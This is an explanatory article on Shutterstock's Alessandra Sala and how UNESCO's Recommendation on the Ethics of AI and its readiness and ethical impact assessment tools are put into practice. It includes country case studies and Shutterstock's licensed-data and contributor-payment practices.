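# Alessandra Sala on putting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into practice

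## Who Alessandra Sala is and what UNESCO's Recommendation asks for

Alessandra Sala is an Italian computer scientist who leads AI and data science at Shutterstock, a company that licenses photographs, video and training data for AI models. Since 2023 she has also worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to persuade governments and companies to act on its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, and the agency published it the following year. It is soft law, meaning states have agreed to it but no court or regulator can enforce it. Sala's public argument is about how ministries and companies should turn the agreed principles into routine practice. Her main UNESCO role has been with Women4Ethical AI (W4EAI), an expert platform the agency launched in 2023 with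 Sala as one of its two chairs.

### From network research to Shutterstock

Sala studied at the University of Salerno. She researches social network analysis, data privacy and distributed algorithms in graph theory, according to FBK Magazine's *Alessandra Sala*, a short profile from an Italian research foundation. Graph theory is the mathematics of points and the links between them, which computer scientists use to represent social networks. A distributed algorithm splits a graph problem among many machines. Privacy is a concern because a map of who knows whom can reveal people's identities even without their names.

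She later headed the Analytics Research unit at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Nokia. *Ms. Alessandra Sala*, an undated biography from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, adds that she led teams there in several locations and contributed to Nokia's AI Ethics Advisory Board, so she had seen a company try to govern its own AI before UNESCO gave her a platform.

By April 2023 she was Director of AI and Data Science at Shutterstock, and by September 2024 Senior Director. She still held the senior post on 27 August 2026, when TIME's *Alessandra Sala* (2026) marked her place on the magazine's yearly list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Shutterstock's *Dr. Alessandra Sala Named to the 2026 TIME100 AI List* (2026) also advertises the company's "rights-cleared" training data, meaning material it has permission to license. Her employer therefore earns money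 from data with a documented origin, and would gain if rules or customers came to demand it. This interest is relevant to her views on responsible data, but is no reason to dismiss them. Shutterstock remains separate from its rival Getty, which called off a merger between them in 2026, according to CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026). The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, had cleared the deal on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business.

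Outside the company, Sala is Global President of Women in AI, a non-profit that works to bring more women into the field. According to UNITAR, its community includes women from 171 countries. Sala was previously chief ambassador of its Irish branch. Women in AI (2024) reported that she received the Grace Hopper Award at the Diversity in Tech Awards in Dublin in September 2024. She also chairs the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which the international standards bodies IEC, ISO and ITU set up in 2024 to coordinate work on deepfakes and on ways of tracing where media came from. *From deepfakes to digital trust*, an article she signed as its chair in July 2026, describes student projects including a tool for checking suspicious images on messaging apps and a map of national rules on AI-generated content.

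### Values, principles and policy areas

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, voted to have the Director-General prepare an international standard on AI ethics. The Conference adopted the resulting Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO says 193 member states adopted it unanimously.

UNESCO declined to fix a definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Its Recommendation covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" at every stage of their life cycle, from research and design through trade, financing and use to dismantling. Anyone who takes part in at least one stage counts as an "AI actor", whether a programmer, an end-user or a corporation. A supplier of training data such as Shutterstock counts as one even when another firm builds the model.

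Four values come first: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles then make the values more concrete:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
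- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that adapts and involves many stakeholders

Most of this is general, but a few provisions are specific. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Humans should generally keep life-and-death decisions, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The drafters acknowledged that the principles can conflict. For example, openness about how a system works may reduce privacy or security. They call for judging each case in context, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. They do not rank the principles, so two governments could weigh the same conflict differently and both claim to follow the text.

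The longest part turns the principles into policy, in eleven areas. The table gives one example from each of what governments should do.

| Policy area | An example of what governments should do |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment | Set out a procedure, particularly for public authorities, for assessing AI systems |
| Ethical governance and stewardship | Investigate and redress harms that AI systems cause |
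| Data policy | Keep evaluating the quality of training data |
| Development and international cooperation | Contribute expertise, funding and data to joint work, especially for poorer countries |
| Environment and ecosystems | Make sure AI actors favour methods that need less data and energy |
| Gender | Set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes |
| Culture | Assess how AI affects the owners of works that developers train it on |
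| Education and research | Develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education |
| Communication and information | Ensure that users can appeal when a platform removes their content |
| Economy and labour | Work with companies and unions on a fair transition for workers at risk |
| Health and social well-being | Keep the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with humans |

### What companies should do, and why the text binds no one

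The Recommendation mainly addresses governments, and most of what it expects of companies reaches them through governments. Member states should put effective measures in place and ensure that companies, universities and civil society adhere to them. Some provisions name companies directly. Companies, like states, should build due-diligence and oversight mechanisms to identify, prevent and account for AI's effects on human rights, and should monitor every phase of a system's life, including its data. If a system could threaten human rights, its developers should test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. People whose rights are affected by an automated decision should be able to learn the reasons for it and make their case to a designated staff member who can correct it. A developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when it sells or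 uses its systems in countries that have none.

Other provisions are much weaker. UNESCO asks governments to encourage companies to consider appointing an independent AI Ethics Officer, which leaves companies free not to appoint one. It also suggests that states might explore certifying AI systems, with different levels of audit, as a form of "soft governance", though even this should not burden small firms and start-ups too heavily. The kind of audit most relevant to Sala's case is a systematic check of a dataset or model for a stated fault, such as missing groups or unequal error rates.

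UNESCO's General Conference recommended that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions call for. The Recommendation is not a treaty, and no state has to ratify it. Companies did not vote on it or sign it. Nearly every provision uses "should", and there is no penalty for ignoring the provisions that use "must", as on the safety of women and girls. States monitor their own policies according to their own conditions and constitutional arrangements, and UNESCO offers methods and help.

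The Recommendation's final provisions leave states' obligations under international law unchanged, so a government that breaches a human rights treaty by using an AI system is still in breach, whatever it thinks of the Recommendation. The text also calls for a good deal of binding national law, including "enforceable transparency protocols", strong enforcement mechanisms and, where necessary, rules on liability. Each country decides how closely to follow it, and any resulting laws would get their force from that country's parliament and courts. By 2024 more than 70 states, still well under half of the 193, had joined a "Group of Friends" to lead the way in carrying out the Recommendation, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

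Because countries start from very different positions, the member states asked UNESCO to develop two practical tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and process for finding out how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a set of questions for judging the effects of a single AI system against the Recommendation's principles.

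### The gender chapter and Women4Ethical AI

Sala's formal role at UNESCO grew out of the Recommendation's sixth policy area, on gender, which takes up seven paragraphs. In it, UNESCO asks states to keep stereotypes and discriminatory biases out of AI systems, to find and redress those already there, and to make sure that AI does not widen existing gaps in pay, education, access to technology or unpaid care work. UNESCO also calls for incentives for women to enter AI research, balanced representation in research teams, top management and boards, and policies against harassment.

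Under the chapter, governments should also set aside dedicated funds in their budgets, include a gender action plan in national digital policy, and direct public innovation money towards programmes and companies "with clear gender representation". Any EIA should cover gender throughout. The chapter sets no numerical targets or deadlines, so a government could report progress on nearly every line and nobody could say it had fallen short.

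UNESCO created W4EAI to speed up work on this chapter. It introduced the platform in March 2023 at the 67th session of the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO spotlights the gender gap in the digital world at CSW67*. GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*, an account of a later conference, places the origin at the 63rd session, but this is almost certainly a slip, since that session met in 2019, before the Recommendation existed. UNESCO formally launched the platform in the last week of April. Its statement of 28 April, which appears in AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023), named two co-chairs: Sala, from industry, and Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences.

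The platform started with seventeen women from universities, civil society, the private sector and regulatory bodies. The Hertie School in Berlin announced that one of them was Joanna Bryson, its professor of ethics and technology. To justify the effort, UNESCO said that women held 20% of technical jobs in machine learning companies and made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of professional software developers. It argued that imbalanced teams and data produce tools that discriminate, and gave the example of medical diagnosis based only on evidence from men.

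The members' task was to share research, contribute to a repository of good practices, push for algorithms and data sources that do not discriminate, and encourage girls, women and under-represented groups to take part in AI. The repository follows from the gender chapter, in which UNESCO offered to help form one. ITU records that the platform's experts also work on the other policy areas, from education to the environment. W4EAI can advise and support ministries and companies and urge them to change what they do, but it cannot make them comply.

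Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General who spoke for the launch, left office in November 2025, and Khaled El-Enany succeeded her. The platform has remained active since then. Its South Asia chapter helped UNESCO organise a panel at the India AI Impact Summit, where speakers previewed a regional study of gender and AI, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UNESCO Hosts Panel on Women in AI at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, the International Association of Universities' *UNESCO Women4EthicalAI Network* (2026) still listed the platform as a working network.

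Sala's exact title in W4EAI is unclear. UNITAR calls her co-chair but gives no date. In August 2026 Shutterstock credited her with "leadership roles" in W4EAI and in AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, another UNESCO network, but did not call her co-chair. She was evidently still a leading figure in W4EAI then, but it is uncertain whether she still chaired it.

### The Global Forum

Much of the public discussion about carrying out the Recommendation takes place at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, where governments, companies and researchers compare policies, regulation and institutions. The forum met in Prague in 2022, in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024, in Bangkok in 2025 and in Riyadh in September 2026. The European Union has helped fund it since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). W4EAI issued a statement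 at the Kranj meeting calling for closer cooperation on gender-inclusive AI (UNESCO, 2024). The Riyadh meeting, the first in an Arab country, ran alongside Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit, and the newspaper Okaz (2026) expected more than 30 sessions and over 100 speakers. Nearly five years after the vote in Paris, the forum was still addressing the problem Sala works on. UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told delegates at the opening ceremony that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI and that the forum would look for ways to turn ethical principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

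## How the two UNESCO tools work

UNESCO launched both tools on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum in Prague, according to its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). The RAM is for governments, and the EIA is for teams that buy or build an AI system. Neither tool produces an overall score or a certificate, so their effect depends heavily on who answers the questions and what they do with the answers.

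### Who carries out a readiness assessment

A RAM starts when a government asks for one, or when UNESCO's headquarters and field offices choose a country. UNESCO staff then seek backing from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate with the researchers. They also set up a National Stakeholder Team. UNESCO's ideal team includes a UNESCO specialist, officials from the ministry in charge of AI and from other ministries, academics from law, public policy, economics and computer science, people from civil society, and a single representative of the private sector.

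The document is inconsistent about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with the national team's support, but in the annex on procedure, the national team leads and a consultant may coordinate its work. This matters because the team includes officials from the ministries whose policies are under review. UNESCO offers the annex only as an example and expects each country to adapt it to its circumstances and budget. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.

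The work begins with a launch event, where UNESCO trains the team and the participants agree on a plan with milestones. The team then fills in the questionnaire. It may hold a workshop halfway through to discuss gaps, and if some data are hard to get, it can go back to the senior officials who backed the project. At a final workshop, a wider group comments on the draft report and discusses whether the country should adopt the EIA. UNESCO publishes the finished report on its online observatory. A government can ask for a new assessment later to check its progress.

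### What the questionnaire covers

The team begins with five general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The rest of the questionnaire covers five dimensions, with figures to look up and questions to answer in words.

| Dimension | Example of a figure | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Score on a cybersecurity index | Do officials need special approval to buy an AI system? |
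| Social and cultural | Gap between men and women in internet use | Do technology companies have to publish diversity statistics? |
| Scientific and educational | Publications on AI ethics per head | Do any courses teach both the technical and the ethical side of AI? |
| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effect on jobs? |
| Technical and infrastructural | Distance to the nearest data centre | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? |

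Many of the figures come from public datasets, and UNESCO can fill some of them in beforehand. For most of the written questions, the team records whether a law or policy exists and, if not, whether one is on the way, then answers follow-up questions about its quality. For a national AI strategy, these include whether a diverse group wrote it, whether it refers to human rights, and whether it has a budget and a body to carry it out. UNESCO also repeatedly asks whether anyone has assessed how well the measure works, which makes it harder for a government to present an unused law as evidence of readiness.

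Some of the figures are weak proxies. One measure of AI talent is the per capita number of Kaggle grandmasters, the top-ranked competitors on a website for data science contests. A small country may have none even if it governs AI well.

The team need not answer every question, but it should cover every category and identify obstacles to better policy. The country report then sums up where the country stands on each dimension. It includes a roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the country, naming the institutions to build or strengthen. There is no formula for turning the answers into advice, and because UNESCO wants the roadmap to reflect national priorities, a weak answer need not lead to a recommendation. UNESCO says it does not intend to rank countries, though it allows comparisons on particular topics.

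### Chile's assessment, and a Dutch comparison

Chile was the first country to publish a RAM report. UNESCO worked on it for a year with the Chilean government and a local consultancy, Foresight Consulting, in partnership with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes three stages: a diagnosis of the national AI landscape, a roadmap involving many stakeholders, and policy recommendations for a national AI strategy.

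The resulting report, UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), found that the country urgently needed to update its data protection and cybersecurity laws. The advice was meant to help the government revise its National AI Policy and develop institutions to govern AI. On 2 May 2024, Chile launched an updated policy with an action plan and introduced an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) presented these as following its recommendations, though Chile might have made some of the changes anyway.

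The Netherlands was the first European country to finish a RAM, according to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, carried out the assessment for the education and interior ministries. Its researchers collected data on about a hundred indicators. In 2024 they held two workshops with officials, academics, a business federation and a legal non-profit, among others, to help draft the recommendations.

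They found that the country was well placed, thanks to early investment, strong legislation and a central register of the algorithms that public bodies use. They also called, vaguely, for continuing attention to AI governance. TNO describes its position as independent, but one of its researchers named TNO's own projects, including the language model GPT-NL, as ways to build on the recommendations. Because TNO also develops AI, it has some interest in what a roadmap favours.

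### What country experts said about gender

Four experts from countries that had carried out a RAM discussed how the RAM treats gender on a panel at the W4EAI conference in Paris on 30 October 2024. UNESCO's programme (2024) lists Sala as a speaker at the opening and closing and on a panel about AI credentials, but not on this panel, so the experts' views are not evidence of hers. The fullest account of the discussion is *Women 4 Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a student's blog post based on the video recording, so the figures below are second-hand.

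The experts complained mainly about missing data. Carolina Aguerre, who ran Uruguay's assessment, valued the detail she got from nearly 200 indicators. The Dutch count of indicators is much lower, probably because it leaves out many follow-up questions. In Uruguay, slightly more women than men used the internet (91% against 89%), but women made up only 45% of people in science and technology. Aguerre found few signs of a strategy to bring women into AI.

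In Mexico, Elena Estavillo Flores had to piece together figures from inconsistent sources. National averages for internet use showed little difference between men and women, but more men used the internet for work, and single-parent households headed by women spent less on mobile broadband. Among pupils who did well in science and mathematics, 27% of girls and 43% of boys hoped for a career in the field. Her proposals included training on bias, action against digital violence, and attention to women's poverty where AI affects work. She also found little government interest in AI and turned to the Senate and an informal group of academics. This fell far short of the high-level support that UNESCO's procedure calls for.

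Julio Pertuzé, a former Chilean under-secretary for the economy, said that universities in Chile did not have to disclose the gender balance of their professors or publications. He used ChatGPT to estimate the balance for 3,704 papers, and it attributed 77% to men and 18% to women. The blog post gives no error rate for this method, so the split is only a rough estimate.

A country can complete the RAM questionnaire without learning much about women's place in its AI industry. The gender indicators mostly concern internet access, schooling and science degrees. UNESCO asks countries how many AI researchers and AI doctorates they have per head, but not how many of these people are women. It also does not ask whether governments have set aside money for gender schemes, although the Recommendation calls for it.

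Saida Belouali, who led the Moroccan assessment, said that women make up 42% of Morocco's engineers, compared with 26% in France, yet people resist efforts against gender bias when they see them as imported by international organisations. Better statistics would not solve that problem, and she wanted local voices to place the idea of gender in the local context. GCED Clearinghouse reported that the session showed how a gender-focused RAM could guide countries towards fairer policies. The blog post suggests a more modest role for the RAM, which exposed gaps in the evidence but left the experts to look elsewhere for remedies.

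UNESCO has since begun to revise the tool. On 28 October 2025 it held a 90-minute focus group on disability at its headquarters (UNESCO, *Disabilities Focus Group for Readiness Assesment Methodology Revision, McGovern III project*, 2025). The 2023 questionnaire has no question about disability, so the revision may fill that gap. No revised edition appears to be public yet.

### How the Ethical Impact Assessment works

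UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive services. Companies can also apply it to their own products, though those without public-sector customers usually do so only by choice. A firm bidding for a government contract may have to answer its questions.

The team first works through four sets of scoping questions. In the project description, the team states the system's aim, users and sector, how widely it will operate, and whether people can opt out of, challenge or reverse its output. The team also lists any outside models or data the system depends on, because a product built on another firm's model may inherit biases that the product's developer cannot control.

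The team then addresses proportionality by explaining why it needs AI at all, whether it considered simpler methods, and how it will keep the project within its purpose. It must also consider whether anyone could use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, whether the system's effects would be hard to reverse, and whether it could affect fundamental rights.

In the governance questions, the team sets out who has the final say and who is responsible for each part of the work. Team members also use an exercise from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, to reflect on how their backgrounds might limit what they notice. Finally, the team plans how to consult the people the system will affect. It identifies who needs the system most and who has the least power to influence it, and decides how much their views can change the project.

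The second part of the EIA has seven sections, which cover the Recommendation's remaining principles.

| Section | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | If someone corrupted the training data, how would the team know? |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity | Does accuracy differ between groups? |
| Sustainability | Has the team measured the system's power consumption? |
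| Privacy and data protection | Can users have their data deleted? |
| Human oversight and determination | Who can override the system's decisions? |
| Transparency and accountability | Do the auditors have any conflicts of interest? |
| Awareness and literacy | Can the public easily report concerns? |

In each section the team also lists the good and bad effects it expects. For each bad effect, it rates how serious the harm would be, on a four-step scale from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", how likely it is, and how far it could be repaired. Death, for example, is rated as almost impossible to repair, and time lost correcting a record as easy to repair. The team also notes whom the effect would harm and for how long. It then explains how its safeguards would reduce the harm, what more it needs to do, and what would justify stopping the system at once.

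The purchasing team can usually answer the questions on purpose and proportionality. Suppliers answer many of the technical ones, either in their bids or after winning the contract. An agency that supplies its own data can answer more, as in UNESCO's example of a team commissioning image recognition for its own picture database. Work on the EIA should start at the project's design stage. The answers then help the team choose a supplier and write the contract, and the team should revisit them regularly once the system is running. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed assessment but does not require it.

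The consequences of a bad answer depend on the stage. At the scoping stage, a project should stop if it is meant for social scoring or mass surveillance, or if its use of AI is out of proportion to its aim. After that, almost everything depends on the team's judgement. The team can change the design, add requirements to the contract or choose another bidder. UNESCO sets no pass mark and no rule for combining the ratings, and it acknowledges that severity is "a relative and not an absolute concept". A team under pressure to buy could rate a serious harm as minor, and outsiders might never find out if the agency kept the assessment private.

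### A worked example: an image generator

The author, not UNESCO, invented this case and all its figures. A city health department wants an image generator to illustrate its leaflets. The supplier, which is not Shutterstock, trained the model on photographs it had licensed.

The proportionality questions start with alternatives that do not involve AI, such as buying existing photographs or hiring a photographer. To assess these, the department needs records of what they cost and how often staff failed to find a suitable picture. If staff failed for only 5 leaflets in 100, the department might use the generator just for those five. It should also try a simpler tool, such as better search software for a photo library, on the same 100 leaflets.

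The department then has to limit the project's scope. It might ban pictures of real people and anything that readers could mistake for medical evidence. A written rule is some evidence of a limit, but a test in which staff try to break the rule is better evidence. Social scoring is irrelevant here, but fundamental rights are relevant because the training photographs show real people. A licence from a photographer does not prove that the people in the picture agreed to its use in training AI, so the department also needs to see the terms of their consent.

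Fairness is harder to judge. UNESCO asks the team to report whether accuracy, or any other measure of performance, differs between groups, but a generated picture of a surgeon can't be scored as accurate or inaccurate, so the department has to choose its own measure. Suppose testers generate 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a surgeon", and 120 show someone who appears to be a woman. That is 12%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. With only 50 pictures, the margin would be about nine points, too wide for the result to be very useful.

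Whether 12% is unfair depends on the comparison. If women appear in 15% of the surgeon photographs in the training data, the model has made an existing imbalance slightly worse. If 30% of the city's surgeons are women, the pictures show women at less than half their real share. If the department wants men and women to appear equally often, the shortfall is larger. UNESCO asks which technical definition of fairness the developers used and mentions several, including demographic parity, which means that groups receive an outcome at equal rates. It does not choose between them, so the department should state its standard before it sees the results.

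The department should also test combinations of characteristics. If only six of the 120 women look over 60, testers need many more pictures to assess how the model depicts older women. Because labelers can judge only how a person appears, several should label each picture independently, and the department should report how often they disagree.

The supplier has to provide most of the evidence about the training data. The useful evidence would be counts of who appears in the photographs and in which roles, compared with the city's population. A licence shows that the supplier had permission to use a photograph, but it doesn't show who is missing from the collection. The department should also check whether every part of the product was trained on licensed material. Image generators often rely on a separate model to interpret the written prompt, and another company may have trained that model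 on text and pictures from the web.

If the test goes badly, the department records and rates the harm. A single leaflet is easy to withdraw, but hundreds of leaflets without women surgeons could reinforce a stereotype over time. The department could ask the supplier to rebalance the data, require a new test after every update and have an editor check each picture. Or it could buy photographs instead.

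### How the tools fit together

The RAM assesses a country and the EIA assesses a single system, so neither can replace the other. Researchers using the RAM can credit the Netherlands with a public register of algorithms without testing any of them. A hospital can use the EIA to discover that its software works badly for some patients, but those patients may still have no regulator to complain to. The tools overlap in one of the RAM's legal questions, where UNESCO asks whether the national AI strategy requires an impact assessment before AI is used in certain fields. If neither the strategy nor any other rule requires one, each agency decides whether to carry out an EIA.

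## Sala's case for shared principles and company practice

Sala argues that companies should put the Recommendation's principles into practice, although nothing in it obliges Shutterstock, her employer, to do so. She offers Shutterstock as proof that a company can follow the principles and profit from it. She has made the argument in parts, across interviews, press releases and short articles. The fullest version is *Ethically Sourced Creativity*, an October 2024 podcast interview from MIT Sloan Management Review.

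Sala argues that a global standard lets each government write rules that fit its own needs. She says companies must build the agreed principles into every model by auditing the data for diversity and the model for bias. She adds that companies should pay people who are missing from the data to add to it, and that those people should have a place in decisions about AI.

### A common text and national rules

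When UNESCO launched W4EAI in April 2023, Sala called for people to "commit to implementing ethical recommendations as a vehicle to protect human rights", according to AIwire. That July, she spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which Shutterstock helped sponsor. ITU's *Ensuring AI…doesn’t leave anyone behind* (2023) paraphrases her as saying that the Recommendation enables governments to design procedures and laws suited to their specific needs. In her words, the shared aim is AI that "serves humanity" and leaves nobody behind.

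The RAM findings for Chile and the Netherlands fit this claim. Chile needed to update its laws, while the Netherlands already had strong ones, so one statute would not have suited both.

Sala wants a global text partly because weaker groups lack influence. In the profile *In AI, diversity is not just an option, it's a necessity*, part of a series sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC, she told Corcoran (2025) that AI needs "global conversations", especially about protecting vulnerable people. For example, she said, Donald Trump and Joe Biden have teams to fight deepfakes, but a poorer mother or an ordinary employee may have neither the money nor the connections to do so.

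Sala supports binding rules as well as soft law. In an undated interview with Mobile World Live, she welcomed the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, as essential for safety and inclusivity, and argued that regulatory limits make innovation possible. When the podcast's hosts asked what she wished AI could do, she instead wished for more governance, as in aviation, where safety comes first. Regulators can enforce the rules airlines work under, so the comparison suggests she wants more than voluntary principles. She didn't say who should write or enforce the rules for AI.

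### Principles in every model

Sala also claims that principles have to reach the engineers. She told ITU that Shutterstock had an ethical framework. Each time the company built a model, she said, "we audit the data resources for diversity". It then audited the model to reduce bias and discrimination.

As with the surgeon pictures, auditing the data by counting images reveals gaps, but only testing the model reveals whether it makes them worse. Repeating both audits for every model matters because new data or a new training method can bring back a fault that engineers had fixed. In the published interview, Sala did not explain how Shutterstock runs the audits, what result would stop a release, or what any audit had found.

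She also wants engineers to question an idea before they build it. In an undated interview on Shutterstock's blog, she gave three questions she would ask about every new project: how to operate in a world we do not fully understand, how to respect human rights, and how people and machines can collaborate equitably. She called this a way to "audit new ideas", though it is closer to a discussion than a systematic check. She argued that diverse teams design more inclusive products, and said one of her data science teams had reached a 40/60 gender balance. A team's make-up may affect which faults its members notice, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular model is biased.

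Sam Ransbotham, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether Shutterstock was at a disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals. Sala replied that its approach was becoming a big advantage. Customers want images they can use without legal trouble, and developers want data that someone has checked. She said that competitors had followed Shutterstock's lead, and Corcoran names Adobe and Getty among them. If Sala is right, companies could spread good practice by competing, without waiting for their governments to act on the Recommendation.

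### People missing from the data

Sala thinks companies should spend money to fill the gaps that audits find. She told ITU that Shutterstock was paying people from marginalised communities "to bring their views into the data". Paying people to take new pictures can add scenes that nobody has photographed before, which a company can't do by discarding some of the most common pictures to rebalance a dataset. The money also goes to the people who were missing from the data.

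Corcoran quotes Sala as saying that minority groups are "awfully under-represented and under-supported" in international discussions of AI. She argues that companies cannot fix the under-representation of women by hiring alone. Managers at Bell Labs told her to hire more women, but she found hardly any candidates. In the blog interview, she said that counting women in the workforce measures the symptoms of the problem, not its causes.

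Sala's remedy was training. She worked with the Irish government on the country's first national master's programme in AI, then noticed that women with jobs and families could not commit to two years of part-time study. So she and her colleagues created a three-month course in which mentors guide small groups of students. Women made up 40% of its participants in 2025. This is evidence that shorter courses can attract women, though Corcoran doesn't report how many went on to work in AI or reached positions where they could influence its design.

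Sala's examples from Shutterstock mostly concern payment rather than influence. A photographer who receives a grant gains no say over which models the company builds. When Shutterstock (2023) announced its ethical framework, it described one form of control for contributors, the right to opt out of deals that supply data to AI developers. About 1% of contributors had opted out by November 2023.

### Licensed and reviewed data

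Sala's main example is the company's library. In the podcast, she said it held 825 million images, videos, 3D models and pieces of music from 3 million contributors across 150 countries. Over some 20 years, she said, reviewers had checked each item for quality and copyright problems and screened out violence and nudity. She contrasted this with scraping, in which developers copy material from the internet in bulk without anyone reviewing it, and so may take in plagiarism, violent content and bias.

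To show the scale, Sala said that a person who spent one second on each of 800 million images would need 44 years, or about 14 hours of viewing a day. The figure supports her argument, since no developer could inspect such a collection shortly before training, while a stock library can spread the work over decades and many reviewers. But reviewers who approve pictures one at a time cannot easily notice what is missing from the whole collection, so their work does not replace the audit for diversity.

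Shutterstock also supplies this material to other developers. In a press release about its partnership with OpenAI, Shutterstock quoted OpenAI as saying that the licensed data was "critical to the training of DALL-E", OpenAI's image generator. In 2023 Shutterstock said it required its AI partners to train only on properly licensed content, and it named NVIDIA, Meta, OpenAI and LG among its partners and collaborators.

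### Payments to contributors

Sala said Shutterstock's contributors can earn money from AI in two ways. When the company sells data to AI companies, it shares the revenue through its Contributor Fund. When a customer buys an image made with its own AI generator, Shutterstock pays contributors a royalty. She acknowledged that each payment is very small but expected the total to become significant if sales grew into the billions. She gave no figures for the contributors' share or for what a typical photographer earns.

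Dividing the money is hard because a generated picture draws on everything the model has learned. Sala admitted that Shutterstock at first set money aside without knowing how to distribute it. She described three methods used across the industry, and an invented example shows how much the choice among them matters. Suppose a fund has $1,000 to share between two photographers, one with 900 pictures of swimmers in the training data and the other with 100 pictures of cups.

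Shutterstock pays by volume, so the swimming photographer would get $900 and the cup photographer $100. A second method pays only for pictures that resemble what customers generate. If customers generated only cups that month, the cup photographer would get the whole $1,000. Sala rejects this because a model learns what a cup is partly by learning what other things look like. The third method pays by popularity in the ordinary marketplace. If the cups made up 80% of the two photographers' sales there, the cup photographer would get $800. Sala objects that this makes the rich richer and neglects less common subjects, which may be the ones a diverse dataset most needs.

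Ransbotham pointed out that rewarding volume has its own flaw, because he could flood the library with ugly pictures of cups. Sala agreed that this was the problem and said that Shutterstock screens out duplicates and near-duplicates before training. She asked "how many strawberry images do you really need" if the library has 200 million of them. The company was also considering methods that would reward quality, which for her includes diversity and uniqueness. Such a method would suit her third claim better, since a newcomer from an underrepresented community usually has few pictures and earns little under a volume rule.

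Sala also argues that the company needs its contributors. She cited research showing that models degrade when developers train them on AI-generated material. She also said that before COVID-19 the library had no pictures of people in protective masks, so a model trained on it might have been unable to produce them in quantity. Photographers then supplied those pictures. In 2025 she told the photography site PetaPixel that image generators "fundamentally depend on real-world data", according to CEPIC's *Shutterstock on Why Photographers Remain Vital in the Age of AI* (2025). This dependence gives Shutterstock a self-interested reason to keep paying photographers, which is probably more reliable than goodwill, though it doesn't settle how much they should receive.

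### Grants to artists

The grants that Sala and her colleagues point to come from Shutterstock's Create Fund. Sejal Amin, then the company's chief technology officer, explained alongside Sala in the July 2023 interview that the fund gives artists from underrepresented areas access to skills and tools, and adds pictures the library lacked. Amin called the fund recent, but Shutterstock says it began as a $300,000 fund in December 2020, before the boom in image generators. The company created it to make the stock library more diverse, and the benefit to AI training came later.

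In 2024 Shutterstock offered grants of up to $10,000, so the original $300,000 would cover 30 grants at the maximum. Thirty photographers could add a lot to the library's coverage of a narrow subject, such as a neglected festival or trade, but they could hardly change the overall balance of 825 million items. Judging the scheme would require knowing which gaps the company had identified and whether the new pictures improved its models.

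### TRUST and the Recommendation

In November 2023 Shutterstock gathered these practices under the name TRUST, which stands for training, royalties, uplift, safeguards and transparency. Sala said in the announcement that other companies could follow it. A year later, on the podcast, she described it as a practical translation of UNESCO's principles, but she didn't match its parts to particular provisions. The closest matches are these:

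| Part of TRUST | What Shutterstock says it does | Closest part of the Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains only on licensed content and lets contributors opt out of data deals | Data policy |
| Royalties | Pays contributors whose work helped train its models | Culture, on the owners of works used in training |
| Uplift | Supports underrepresented artists | Fairness and non-discrimination |
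| Safeguards | Blocks violent and adult images and protects customers from legal claims | Safety and security |
| Transparency | Labels AI-generated content | Transparency and explainability |

Shutterstock's commitments fit UNESCO's principles reasonably well, but not completely. The company made no commitment on energy use, which would come under UNESCO's principle of sustainability. It also did not mention the audits for diversity and bias that Sala had described four months earlier. It promised to "strive to improve representation", but set no test for whether representation had improved.

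The company did not mention UNESCO in the announcement either. It presented TRUST as a summary of commitments it had kept for two decades, so some of the practices are older than the Recommendation. Sala says her work with UNESCO shaped the framework. She told Corcoran that Shutterstock had allowed her to turn international discussions into "a practical ethical framework". Both accounts may be true, since a company can reorganise old practices around new principles. But TRUST is better evidence that the principles are compatible with Shutterstock's business than that they changed it.

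### Her appearances at UNESCO and elsewhere

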